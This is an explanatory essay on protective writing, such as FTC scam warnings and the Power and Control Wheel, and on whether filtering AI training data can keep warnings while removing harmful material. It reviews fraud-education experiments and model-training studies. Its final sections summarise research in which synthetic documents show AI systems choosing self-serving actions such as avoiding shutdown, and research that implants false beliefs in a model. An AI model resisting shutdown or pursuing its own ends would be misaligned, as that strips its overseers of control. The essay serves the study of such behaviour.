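# Protective writing that describes harm, and whether AI training data can keep one without the other

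## What is protective writing, and why does it describe the harm?

Protective writing is text that helps people notice, avoid or stop a harm. Examples include scam warnings, guides to recognising an abusive partner, security advisories about faulty software, and replies that rebut a hateful post. To warn of a harm, the writer usually has to describe it. This was once a problem for editors and public officials, and it is now one for AI developers too, because large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) learn from enormous collections of text. A developer who wants a model that never learned to defraud people may decide to delete the text about fraud, which includes the warnings.

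### A scam warning, sorted

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices consumer fraud, has warned for years about callers who pose as a grandchild or other relative in trouble and ask for money immediately. *Examples of Family Emergency Scams* is the agency's standing guide to the fraud, and Infobae reported in *Cómo saber si la voz de un familiar en una llamada* (2026) that the agency issued a new alert on 18 November 2026. According to Cohen, in *FTC says a scammer posing as a grandchild*, reported losses to all kinds of fraud among Americans aged 60 and over rose from roughly $600 million in 2020 to about $3 billion in 2025. The agency's announcement of those figures does not give a separate number for these calls.

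Almost everything in the standing guide falls under one of three heads.

| Kind of sentence | What the FTC tells the reader |
|---|---|
| What the attacker does | Scammers find names, addresses and other details on social media or in a relative's hacked email, or simply guess. They bring in a fake lawyer, police officer or doctor. Some clone the relative's voice with a short audio clip and a voice-cloning program. They count on fear to make the target pay before checking. |
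| What the target can notice | The caller calls it urgent, claims that only the target can help, and may ask for secrecy. Payment has to go by wire transfer, cryptocurrency, payment app or gift-card numbers. |
| What the target should do | Don't trust the voice. Hang up, or promise to call back. Ask something only the real relative would know. Ring the relative on a number you know is right, and ask someone else in the family even if the caller said not to. |

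The sorting takes some judgement. A demand for gift cards is both something the scammer does and something the target hears, and it is in the second row only because the target can observe it. The request for secrecy is a sign, while the FTC's explanation of it (the scammer doesn't want relatives to hear the story and recognise a scam) belongs with the method. A shorter FTC alert is almost impossible to divide this way, because removing the scam would leave no story. Myra gets a call from "Max", who claims that her grandson Jon is in jail in Mexico and needs $500 for bail, then $700 more to get his passport back, and that she mustn't tell his parents. She has heard about such calls, so she hangs up and rings Jon, who is on his way to class.

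If an editor deletes the first row, the rest is short and still useful. The FTC prints something very similar on a bookmark about a grandchild who calls or emails needing money urgently. The advice is to stop, not be rushed, and check with a family member. Anyone who follows it every time is safe from the ordinary version of the fraud, even if they have never heard of voice cloning. The instructions therefore work without a description of the attack, so the case for including one must rest on something else.

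The argument for describing the harm is that people drop an instruction when their situation seems to be an exception. In March 2023 the FTC described a reader who knows about grandparent scams but hesitates because the caller sounds just like her grandson. The voice feels like better evidence than a leaflet. Knowing the scammers' method gives her a reason to doubt it, because a short clip from the internet is enough to copy a voice. Similarly, a caller's knowledge of her street and her grandson's name looks like proof unless she has read that scammers collect such details from social media. A familiar number on the screen also looks like proof until she learns that scammers can falsify it. The US communications regulator gives this reason for telling people to dial the number saved in their contacts, in an alert that Infobae also covers.

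Warning signs can also mislead when their purpose isn't explained. In WSOC-TV's *‘The crying. The theatrics’* (2026), a local news report, Jay Mattier recounts a call from someone who sounded like a young man he had helped to raise. The caller was crying, spoke of a car accident, a pregnant woman on her way to hospital and a broken nose, and sent Mattier to a "lawyer" who wanted $5,000 towards a $50,000 bond. Mattier decided against paying, and at around the same time the real young man telephoned, unhurt. The lawyer had been polite and had let the family hang up and think it over, which the reporter calls unusual. A reader who knew only that scammers press for instant payment might have found this reassuring. It helps more to know that the crying disguises the voice and that an injury excuses whatever still sounds wrong. The US Postal Service gives a similar explanation in a warning about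 the same fraud, noting that the calls may come late at night on purpose, when people aren't thinking clearly.

Foster's *Callers who claim an adult child was arrested and text barcodes* describes a newer version of the scam, reported in an alert of 28 September 2026 from the inspector general of the US Social Security Administration. The caller texts a barcode or QR code, the victim loads cash onto it at a shop and reads back a code, and the money is gone within minutes. Advice to guard one's Social Security number doesn't help, because the caller never needs it. Barcodes aren't on the FTC guide's list of suspicious payments either, so a reader who has only memorised the list may not suspect one. But the FTC also explains that scammers choose payments that are hard to get back, and a reader who understands this can apply it to a barcode.

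The FTC is open about describing scams to help people avoid them. Its *How to spot a postcard scam targeting veterans* (2026), which warns about mailings for a benefits programme that doesn't exist, begins its account of the fraud with "Here's how this scam works so you can avoid it." A notice among the FTC's *consumer alerts* for 2026 includes the claim that "talking about scams helps people avoid them". These statements show the FTC's purpose, but they aren't evidence of how the warnings affect readers. The cases above show how a description could help, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does and how much description a warning needs. The FTC also gives little detail. It tells the public that voice-cloning programs exist and need only a short clip, but it doesn't name a program or explain how to run one.

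### Other writing that has to disclose a harm

Guides to recognising abuse have to explain how separate acts fit together, because the single acts in a controlling relationship often look ordinary. A partner asks where you are, offers to look after the bank card, or dislikes a particular friend. The guides describe how isolation from friends makes control over money easier, and how an apology after violence can keep someone from leaving. Guides for parents about the grooming of children explain how an adult wins trust and turns small secrets into larger ones. Someone who wanted to abuse a partner or groom a child could read the same pages as suggestions.

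A security advisory has to disclose a weakness. The maker of a program, or a public body, tells the people who run it which versions contain a flaw, what an attacker could do with the flaw, and which update fixes it. Administrators with hundreds of machines need these details to decide what to repair immediately and what can wait. Attackers read the same advisories, and some machines stay unrepaired for months. Security professionals disagree about how much detail an advisory can leave out.

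Counterspeech, meaning replies that oppose hateful or false posts, often has to repeat the offending words. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses existing datasets that pair such posts with replies, many written by experts or recruited participants. In one pair, the post describes a Covid vaccine as an experimental gene therapy, and the reply says it is inaccurate to call the vaccine "an experimental gene therapy". A writer who avoided the phrase would struggle to show readers which claim was false. The researchers point to the same need in journalism, scholarship, teaching, legal disclosures and personal testimony.

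### Use and mention

Philosophers of language distinguish using words from mentioning them, and this is the difference between the post and the reply. Using words means doing something with them, such as asserting, threatening or asking for money, while mentioning them means talking about the words themselves or about someone having said them. Gligorić and colleagues give the example that someone who says bananas have a peel uses the word, while someone who says "bananas" has seven letters mentions it. The kinds of mention that matter for counterspeech are attributing words to a speaker and commenting on the words as words. Formal writing marks mentions with quotation marks or italics, but people online often leave these out, so readers have to work out from the rest of the sentence whether the writer endorses the phrase.

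When the scammer called Mattier and said, "Dad, I've got into an accident," the words were an act of fraud. The news report quotes them as evidence of that fraud, but a program that matches phrases would treat both uses alike.

With insults, threats and scam messages, harmful text generally uses the words and protective text mentions them, because the harm lies in somebody addressing the words to a victim. This distinction works badly for information, because it describes what a writer does with words, not what a reader could do with the content. When the FTC writes that a scammer needs only a short audio clip, it uses the sentence to state a fact, which is as true for a scammer who reads the page as for a grandmother. Harmful text can also mention words. A manual for fraudsters, for example, might include a sample script with every line in quotation marks.

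### What a model learns from text, and why developers filter it

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token from those before it. Suppose the text is "putting money on a gift" and the next token is "card". The model's error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave "card", so a probability of 0.2 gives an error of about 1.61, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make "card" more likely in similar contexts. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens, and the model picks up facts, styles and habits of reasoning because they improve its predictions.

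That calculation does not take a text's purpose into account, so a scam message and a warning about it are both just sequences to predict. Purpose can still affect what a model learns, because the surrounding words differ (a warning, unlike a scam, tends to end with a number for reporting fraud) and a model that uses those words predicts better. Only experiments on trained models can show how strong this effect is and whether a model also learns the attack from the warning.

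Data filtering means removing selected material from the training data before the model learns from it. The simplest filters delete documents that contain words from a list. Others use a classifier, a smaller model that scores each document for how harmful it appears, and discard those that score above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff raises recall, the share of harmful documents that the filter catches, but also tends to raise the false-positive rate, the share of harmless documents that it removes. The FTC guide uses the same vocabulary as the scam, including bail money, gift cards, secrecy and urgency, so a filter could easily remove it by mistake. Researchers have measured how often real filters make this mistake. A developer can also filter at the level of tokens, removing only the flagged words inside a document, which comes close to deleting the first row of the table above.

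Developers accept these losses because the alternative has a known weakness. They can leave the text in and later train the model to decline certain requests, which is called refusal training. But the knowledge stays in the model, and users keep finding phrasings that extract it. If a developer publishes the model's parameters, other people can train the refusals away. A model never trained on the material has less of this knowledge to extract. Developers also remove text because a model trained on less abuse may produce less of it, and because some material is illegal to possess.

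### Three senses of separability

Whether a developer can remove the harmful part and keep the protective part depends on what "separating" them means, and it can mean at least three things.

Separating *documents* means sorting a collection to keep the warnings and remove the attacks. For family-emergency fraud this looks feasible, at least for a careful human reader, who would not confuse the FTC guide with a script that tells a caller when to start crying. The news report about Mattier is harder to classify because it contains a good part of such a script. Still, this is a labelling problem, and someone can check the result by reading a sample of what the filter kept and removed.

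Separating *knowledge* means removing the facts an attacker needs while leaving the facts a defender needs. Even careful sorting of documents may achieve little here, because a single sentence can serve both. If a developer deleted every scam script and kept every official warning, the model would still learn from the warnings that a short clip is enough to copy a voice. If the developer deleted that fact too, the model couldn't use it to warn potential victims. Some knowledge overlaps less. Knowing which voice-cloning program works best on a bad phone line is mostly useful to scammers, while the address for reporting fraud mostly helps their targets. The size of the overlap will vary across harms such as fraud, software flaws and dangerous biology.

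Separating *abilities* means having a model that can recognise a scam message but cannot write a convincing one. Inspecting the training text can't establish whether a model is like this. One ability can exist without the other even when both draw on the same facts, just as many people can tell a bad forgery from a real signature without being able to forge one. So even if the knowledge turned out to be inseparable, a model might recognise the fraud and write it badly. A model that had read only warnings might just as easily put together a working scam from the descriptions, and the developer would then have gained very little from separating the documents perfectly. Even if a filter can't tell a warning from an attack, a developer can still try to change the model's behaviour after training, which doesn't require sorting documents.

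## How much of the attacker's method must a warning reveal?

To test the FTC's claim that talking about scams helps people avoid them, several teams have warned some people but not others, then tried to fool everyone. Warnings often help, though the effect tends to be small or to fade. The experiments provide weaker evidence that a warning needs much detail about the attack.

### A three-minute lesson about investment fraud

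*Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on a nationally representative panel of US adults, 1,976 of whom completed the first survey in May 2019. About a third watched a three-minute video on investment fraud, a third read the same material as text, and the rest had no lesson. Everyone then read three investment offers, two adapted from real fraudulent pitches and one copied word for word from a large brokerage firm. Participants rated how likely they would be to invest if they had the money, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (extremely).

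Half of the people who had taken a lesson were due to repeat it three months later in the other format. At six months, the researchers retested 1,780 of the original participants, adding some new offers.

| Average willingness to invest (1–10) | No lesson | One lesson | Lesson and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent offers, same day | 5.41 | 3.03 (text), 3.21 (video) | – |
| Genuine offer, same day | 5.14 | 4.51 (text), 4.80 (video) | – |
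| Fraudulent offers, six months later | 5.8 | 5.6 (text), 5.7 (video) | 5.2 |
| Genuine offers, six months later | 4.8 | 4.5 to 4.8 | 4.6 |

The lesson cut people's interest in the frauds by about 40 percent on the day they took it. Participants who had no lesson estimated a 28.8 percent chance of losing money in the frauds and a 32.4 percent chance in the genuine fund, so they trusted the frauds slightly more. Those who read the text lesson estimated 55.7 and 36.4 percent.

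The lesson's omissions matter here as much as the size of its effect. It names five persuasion techniques, including "phantom riches" (guaranteed or spectacular returns) and scarcity, briefly explains why they work, and tells readers to look the seller up in a regulator's records. It includes no sample pitch and doesn't explain how a fraudster finds customers or collects the money. One of the fraudulent offers promised between 2 and 3.4 percent a day. The lesson never describes such a scheme, but people who had taken the lesson still rated the offer lower. A description of techniques was enough for them to recognise an unfamiliar fraud, at least within the same survey and with no real money at stake.

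Six months later, a single lesson had no detectable effect, but people assigned the reminder were about half a point less willing to invest in the frauds than people with no lesson, a reduction of 9.5 percent. Repetition may not be the reason, because the reminded group had seen its last lesson three months before the test and the single-lesson group six months before. The effect of a single lesson might also last three months and then fade.

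The lasting benefit went mostly to people who scored higher on tests of cognitive ability and financial literacy. Six months later, people in the lowest third for cognitive ability who had only read the text put the chance of losing money in the frauds 5.9 percentage points lower than similar people who had read nothing. Two of the four authors worked for the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, which helped fund the study, but the team registered its hypotheses before collecting data.

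### Specific examples and general advice

Burke and colleagues didn't test a lesson that described particular scams. Scheibe and colleagues had compared the two approaches in a 2014 field experiment, which the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* summarises. Volunteers telephoned people who had already fallen for telemarketing fraud. They warned some about the scam the researchers would later imitate, warned others about a different scam, and gave a control group no warning. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant rang with the mock scam, offering help with a federal grant for a $279 fee, and asked them to accept a package containing an invoice.

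Both warnings made people less likely to say yes without hesitation. The matching warning produced more flat refusals, while the warning about another scam produced more people who voiced doubts but accepted the package anyway. Specific detail therefore had an advantage at first, but after four weeks only the warning about the other scam still worked.

Phishing allows a much larger comparison. Phishing emails trick people into clicking a link or entering a password, and many employers test their staff with harmless imitations. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight months of these tests on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. Employees who clicked went straight to a training page, except those in a randomly chosen control group, who saw an error message. Two of the four training groups got general advice on spotting phishing.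 The other two got a page that pointed out the warning signs in the exact email that had just fooled them.

The extra detail made no visible difference. With the study's ten emails weighted equally, the published failure rates average 13.8 percent in the control group, 12.0 percent with general training and 12.0 percent with specific training. The average benefit of training, 1.7 percentage points, is tiny compared with the differences between emails. Fewer than 2 percent of recipients clicked on a notice about their Outlook password, while nearly 31 percent clicked on one about vacation policy.

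But most employees hardly looked at the training. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent of them. The experiment is therefore good evidence about training as companies deliver it, but weak evidence about how a detailed example affects someone who reads it. Employees who had finished an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to fail a later test than those who received one and didn't finish. They may have learned something from the lesson, or careful people may be more likely to finish lessons. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because finishing a static page brought no such benefit.

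In *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the effect of training's content from the effect of the reminder it provides. They sent three imitation phishing emails to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some employees who fell for one saw a training page. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, which contained no lesson but warned that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group got no feedback.

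Among people who had entered login details at least once, 23.6 percent of the control group did so for two emails, compared with 21.2 percent of those sent to the training page and 14.0 percent of those who got the warning email. For all three emails, the shares were 7.9, 0.7 and 1.5 percent, or about ten people, one person and two people. Both treatment groups did better than the control group, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Lain and colleagues conclude that training works by reminding people to be careful, but the warning email did more than remind them, since it also threatened compulsory training and copied in their boss. The company already ran phishing refreshers every year, so the training page may have added little.

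*Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an earlier and longer study from Lain's group, followed about 14,000 employees for 15 months and had more discouraging results. Employees who got training pages failed more often than those who got none.

### Knowing the trick and falling for it anyway

A warning only helps if people think of it at the right moment. *Effective forewarning requires central route processing* (Daiku, Kugihara and colleagues, 2020) cites a Japanese police survey in which 70.7 percent of scam victims already knew how the scammers operated, and 67.4 percent said the possibility of a scam hadn't occurred to them at the time. The figures cover only victims, so they leave out everyone who knew the method and hung up. The FINRA Foundation's *Does One Size Fit All?* (2022), which drew on 1,375 US and Canadian consumers who had reported scams or attempted scams, found that people who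 lacked prior knowledge of the scam were more likely to respond and lose money. This is a correlation, but it suggests that knowing about a scam helps.

Daiku and colleagues then tested whether distraction stops people from using a warning. In a seemingly unrelated questionnaire, some participants read that white letters on a black background make readers gullible and that con artists exploit this. The researchers had made the effect up. Participants later saw a bottled water advertisement in white on black, which some read carefully and others read while doing sums. On a seven-point scale of how manipulative the advertiser seemed, careful readers gave 5.01 if they had seen the warning and 4.20 if they hadn't. Distracted readers gave 4.47 and 4.35, too close to count as a difference. Nearly all the forewarned participants could pick the effect out of a list afterwards, so most of the distracted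 ones had not forgotten it.

A crying grandchild on the telephone is a much stronger distraction than mental arithmetic. *Mental States*, an analysis of interviews about mobile scams, also lists emotional states among the things that make people comply. More detail about the method may not help someone in that state. A short instruction to hang up and ring back might, although none of these experiments compared the two.

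Telling people how to read doesn't seem to be enough. In *Compliance with mass marketing solicitation*, Nolte, Hanoch and colleagues (2021) showed 701 people a letter announcing a $500,000 sweepstakes prize and told them to focus either on its details or on its gist. The instruction made no difference, and 43 percent were willing to call the number.

### Do warnings make people distrust honest messages?

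In the investment experiment, the text lesson slightly reduced interest in the genuine fund, by 0.63 points, compared with more than two points for the frauds. Six months later, there was no significant drop in interest in the genuine fund. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment with small businesses in Nigeria in which timely lessons about fraud raised trust in digital financial services. The phishing study at UC San Diego Health can't show whether employees ignored more of their real email, because it recorded only what they did with imitation attacks.

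The bottled-water experiment is a reason for caution. It used a made-up warning sign and an ordinary advertisement for water. Careful readers who had seen the warning were still less inclined to buy, averaging 2.33 on the seven-point scale, compared with 3.26 for those who hadn't. People will apply an unreliable sign as readily as a reliable one, so a warning that lists things honest senders also do will make people trust those senders a little less.

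### The Power and Control Wheel

Evidence about phone scams by strangers may not apply to abuse at home. The FTC's *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* distinguishes fraud by strangers from financial exploitation by relatives and carers, and cautions against conflating research on preventing the two.

The best-known guide to abuse by a partner is the Power and Control Wheel, a one-page diagram that the Domestic Abuse Intervention Project in Duluth, Minnesota, drew up in the 1980s from the accounts of women with violent partners. "Power and control" is at the hub, and physical and sexual violence form the rim. Between them are eight groups of tactics: intimidation, emotional abuse, isolation, minimising and blaming, using the children, male privilege, economic abuse, and coercion and threats. Each group has a few short examples. Under economic abuse, for instance, the man keeps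 his partner from getting a job or makes her ask him for money.

The Wheel puts these acts in one picture because a victim usually experiences them one at a time. She may think of the money as a quarrel about budgeting and of his dislike of her sister as a clash of personalities. When she sees them side by side, with violence around the edge, she can recognise a pattern and has words to describe it to someone else. A leaflet that said only that some partners are controlling would give her nothing to compare with her own life.

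The Wheel has to describe what abusers do, and it describes nearly all of it. But it gives each tactic only a phrase, and doesn't explain, for example, how to turn a woman against her sister without her noticing. Advocates use it widely, which suggests that victims find it recognisable, but that is weaker evidence than a randomised trial like the one Burke and colleagues ran.

### Why suicide-prevention guidelines leave out the method

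Guidelines for writing about suicide, by contrast, leave out the method. The World Health Organization advises journalists to say where people can get help and not to describe the method or the place. Prevention campaigns also teach warning signs, such as talking about being a burden, withdrawing from friends or giving away treasured possessions. A friend can notice these signs without knowing anything about methods.

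There is good reason for the silence, because details of the method may endanger the readers the writer hopes to protect. In a 2020 *BMJ* paper, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled studies of news coverage and found that suicides by the same method rose by about 30 percent after reports named the method a celebrity had used. The studies were observational, but they counted deaths, a more direct measure of harm than the fraud experiments provide.

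Even here, the rule depends on the audience. A counsellor who asks the family of someone at risk to put particular things out of reach has to name those things. The counsellor is telling only people who need the information, unlike a newspaper, which reaches the general public.

### Signs the target can see and steps the perpetrator needs

These cases support distinguishing the signs a target or bystander can see from the steps a perpetrator needs to carry out the harm. Suicide warnings can give the signs and omit the method because the two barely overlap. With a controlling partner, the signs and the steps overlap almost completely because the victim experiences the tactics directly.

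It is hard to warn people about fraud without revealing the method, because so much of the method consists of talking to the victim. *Telemarketing Fraud*, a leaflet for residents from Essex, Vermont, lists warning signs that are all things the caller may say, such as "You must act 'now' or the offer won't be good." That line works as a warning sign because the target can hear it and the scammer needs it. Wisconsin's consumer agency, DATCP, explains that the caller makes one request to stop a grandparent from hanging up and checking with someone else. An editor who removed everything useful to the caller would also remove the warning sign and the explanation.

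The investment lesson has the same difficulty in a milder form. It teaches readers that scarcity persuades people. One of the fraudulent offers in the test claims to be open only to "a limited number of investors", a line that anyone who had read the lesson could have written.

The victim never hears other parts of a fraud, such as getting telephone numbers, disguising where the calls come from, and making the money disappear. Warnings can usually leave out how to do these things without making the reader less safe. The exception is a hidden step that makes false evidence look genuine. A grandmother can't hear that software produced her grandson's voice, so she needs to know that such software exists. A woman whose partner always knows where she has been may need to know that he could be tracking her phone. In both cases, the target needs to know that the step is possible and what to do about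 it, but not how to carry it out.

This gives a developer sorting text a workable way to separate warnings from instructions on the technical side of fraud, where operating instructions add little protection. It helps much less with persuasion, because the same sentence often both warns readers about a technique and shows how to use it.

### Do offenders learn from warnings?

There is little evidence on what offenders learn from warnings. The fraud and phishing experiments above measured only how warnings affected potential victims. *What Kinds Of Telemarketing Schemes Are Out There?*, a guide to telephone fraud, claims that dishonest telemarketers work widely publicised business news into their pitches. If so, they follow the news, but they may not study warnings or get better at fraud by reading them.

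The Power and Control Wheel is an unusual case because its intended readers include offenders. The Duluth programme uses it in groups for men who have been violent, to get them to recognise their own behaviour. A man could conceivably learn a new tactic from it, or learn terms he could use to accuse his partner of abuse. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to track the men's later conduct and compare it with that of similar men who never saw the Wheel.

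The suicide research is the clearest measurement of readers taking up a method they had read about, but it concerns people in danger from themselves, so its figures can't be applied to fraudsters. An experienced fraudster presumably learns nothing from a leaflet about urgency. A beginner might learn something, but how much is unknown. Offenders could also use warnings to learn which signs to avoid. A scammer who reads that gift cards arouse suspicion can ask for a barcode payment instead. He would find it harder to stop hurrying people, because hurry keeps them from checking his story.

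## Does a model learn the attack from text that warns against it?

Researchers can't easily find out what fraudsters learn from warnings, but they can train a language model on chosen text and test it afterwards. Their experiments suggest that a model can learn harmful material even from text that condemns it. The surrounding text also affects the result, sometimes a great deal, especially whether the model becomes inclined to do what it has learned about.

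### The scammer inside the news report

The news report about Jay Mattier was written by an honest reporter, mostly in the reporter's own words. But after "Dad, I've got into an", the next word is the scammer's, and the training procedure scores the model's prediction of it as it does any other. Suppose the model gives "accident" a probability of 0.05, so its error is about 3.00. If training on similar reports raises the probability to 0.4, the error falls to about 0.92. Knowing how reporters write helps little here, so the model has to learn what such callers say, for example that there has been an accident or an arrest and that a lawyer will ring shortly.

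The same thing happens when a court judgment reproduces a fraudulent letter, or when someone posts a suspicious message and asks whether it's real. The model reduces its error by learning to predict both writers and to recognize signs of a switch between them, such as an opening quotation mark. So at first it may learn only that a scammer's words tend to follow a certain kind of introduction. That is little protection, because anyone can type the introduction and let the model continue.

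This argument applies only to warnings that contain the scammer's words. The FTC's bookmark doesn't quote a caller. Reporters who quote scammers pick the striking lines and depend on what a frightened person remembers. A model trained only on their reports might write a good opening for a scam but be poor at the long, patient conversation that leads to the payment.

### Removing authors and removing content

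Even if a developer could identify everyone who had ever committed fraud and delete everything they had published, the remaining text would still include news reports, court judgments and pasted scam messages, because honest people report what fraudsters do. Removing harmful authors therefore doesn't remove harmful behaviour from the text. To do that, the developer has to delete scam dialogue no matter who wrote it down, which also removes the quotations from warnings.

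Honest people write down scammers' lines when they report a fraud, and a system trained on text imitates what people write. This is a problem for AI systems that are meant to be safe because they imitate people. Such systems rely on the idea that a perfect copy of a decent person would do only what that person might do, so it would never defraud anyone if the person never would.

A perfect imitator would write those lines exactly as often as honest people do, and in the same kind of report. It is as safe as the people it imitates when it writes whole documents, but it can be less safe when someone else writes the beginning. Suppose one honest document in 100,000 contains a full scam script, always introduced by the sentence "This is the call, word for word", and that sentence appears equally often in documents without a scam. A perfect imitator would produce a scam script once in 100,000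 attempts if it started from a blank page, but half the time if it started from that sentence. Its imitation is equally accurate in both cases, but the safety argument covered only documents it writes from the start.

An honest person handed a half-written scam script would refuse to finish it, but a collection of finished documents contains few such refusals. A developer who wants a model to imitate the refusal therefore needs examples of people responding to requests, including improper ones. Even with those examples, a faithful imitator would write a convincing scam if someone gave it a good reason, similar to the reasons novelists and fraud trainers sometimes have for writing one.

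### French from English pages

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is an early example of a model learning from quotations. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) recounts that GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents, a few of which contained scraps of French. In one, the writer uses an English sentence to introduce the French saying "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". The developers found that the model could still produce some basic French when given suitable text to continue.

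Deleting pages written in French from GPT-2's training data left the French that English speakers quoted. Deleting pages written by scammers would similarly leave the scam messages that warnings quote. The comparison isn't exact, since the GPT-2 result concerned only basic French and a convincing fraud takes more than a few stock phrases. But the result shows that a model can gain an ability from short passages inside documents about something else.

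Rathi and Radford also cite 2023 work by Grosse and colleagues, who used influence functions to estimate how a model's output would change if a given piece of text counted for more or less in training. They calculated this for single tokens and found that influence varied substantially within one document. A short quotation could therefore affect the model much more than its length suggests. This variation is one reason Rathi and Radford tried filtering tokens instead of whole documents.

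### Knowing how and being inclined

When GPT-2 learned French, it gained an ability. Developers also worry about inclination, meaning how readily a model does something unasked or when it has an acceptable alternative. A model may be able to write an excellent scam but never do so unprompted, while a weak model might try to deceive its users but do it very badly.

The quoted-attacker argument is mainly about ability. To test it directly, researchers could train a model from scratch on text that includes warnings about fraud but no scams, then ask it to write a scam. None of the experiments below does this. Most either start with a model that can already do the harmful thing or give the model a choice that takes no skill, and measure whether training on descriptions changes how often it misbehaves.

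### Code marked "DO NOT USE"

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested whether a warning label keeps a model from copying the labeled material. He further trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on several collections of text. One contained only secure code, and the others mixed secure code with material about security flaws. He then asked the model for programs in which such flaws could easily occur, such as database queries and login systems.

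| Added training text | Answers containing insecure code |
|---|---|
| None (no further training) | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without insecure code | 33.3% |
| Indirect references, such as hacking in fiction | 23.3% |
| Only secure examples | 10.0% |

The label made hardly any difference to how often the model wrote insecure code, but every answer from the model trained on labelled code also reproduced the label. A programmer who received such an answer would see a notice not to use the code, which is much better than receiving the same code without comment.

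These results are weak evidence for a general rule. All six rates are multiples of 1/30, which suggests about 30 answers per condition. A test of that size could easily miss a real difference of 15 or 20 percentage points between labelled and unlabelled code. The prose descriptions appeared to double the original rate, but that would amount to only about five extra answers. Since the model already wrote insecure code before the extra training, the experiment mostly shows a change in how often it does so.

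Enkhbayar also examined the internal activity of another small model, Gemma-2-2B. One feature, a pattern of activity associated with running code, was about equally strong when the model wrote insecure code with or without a warning, and much weaker when it wrote secure code. He concludes that the model doesn't separate describing a flaw from committing it. But the model was writing insecure code in both the warning and no-warning cases, so similar activity is unsurprising. A better comparison would have included prose that explained the flaw without containing it.

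### Claims marked as false

Labels also do little to stop a model from absorbing false claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, on 40,000 generated documents that presented an invented claim as true, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. Some claims were plausible, such as that a golfer rejected an offer in 2022, and others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The researchers then asked the model questions to test whether it treated the claim as true.

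In one version, every document began with a notice that it was synthetic and intended to make a model believe something false. Another version added a summary of which parts were false. Both notices weakened the model's belief in the absurd claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the plausible ones. When the researchers asked the model directly whether it could trust the documents, it easily spotted the notice and recognised that they were false, but training on them still changed its answers.

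Context that told the model to pretend did work. The researchers put the material into chats, each of which opened with an instruction saying that the facts were false but the model must pretend they were true. When they later removed the instruction and asked ordinary questions, the model no longer gave the false answers. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training had changed how the model role-plays but not its normal answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document also helped, but didn't completely prevent the false answers.

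A good debunking article gives reasons against the false claim throughout, while Slocum's documents argued for the claim at length beneath a notice. They are more like a scam message with a notice attached than an FTC guide. The chats are closer to quotation in that they make clear somebody is speaking in a role. The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary quotation marks and phrases like "the caller said" have a similar effect.

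### An AI that considers the bad option and rejects it

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied inclination by testing whether text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly itself. The researchers trained their models from scratch, which is rare because it is expensive. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality material.

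The researchers trained one model on the unfiltered collection. For a second, they used a blocklist to remove most text about AI. Some terms were enough on their own to exclude a document, including the names of AI companies and of film villains such as HAL 9000. More general words, such as "robot", counted only if the document also contained a negative word such as "dangerous". The filter removed 9.3 percent of the web text and 7.9 percent of the later material, and the researchers replaced the removed text by repeating documents they had kept.

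Two more models were trained on the unfiltered collection plus synthetic documents written by other language models. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text and included news articles, research papers, lectures and science fiction. In each one, an AI system had to choose between an action its developers would accept and one that would serve its own ends, such as avoiding being switched off. The AI chose the acceptable action in one model's documents and the self-serving action in the other's. Both sets also explained why the AI had rejected the other option.

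The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions that posed the same kind of choice. In one, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or to the system's own values. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios behind 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect spread beyond those scenarios. They tested the models before and after the later training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. The figures after that training come from tests whose instructions described the model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant.

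| Share of bad choices | Covered scenarios, before later training | Held-back scenarios, before | Covered scenarios, after | Held-back scenarios, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI choosing badly | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Unfiltered, plus AI choosing well | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
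| Text about AI removed, plus AI choosing well | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% | 5.9% |

Random guessing would give the bad choice half the time, so the unfiltered model had only a slight preference for good behaviour. Removing text about AI helped, but this can't show that warnings caused the bad choices, because the blocklist also removed news, fiction and technical writing. One document it removed listed six types of AI that the writer thought ethical developers should avoid.

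The documents in which the AI chose well had a far larger effect than the filter. Bad choices fell by about 35 percentage points on the covered scenarios, and by almost as much on the others. Like protective writing, these documents describe the bad option and the reasons for rejecting it. The FTC's story of Myra, who hears the whole scam and then hangs up, is similar. Describing a temptation in these documents was therefore not enough to make the model give in to it. Both sets of synthetic documents discussed both options, so the difference between them came largely from which one the AI chose and how the document explained the choice.

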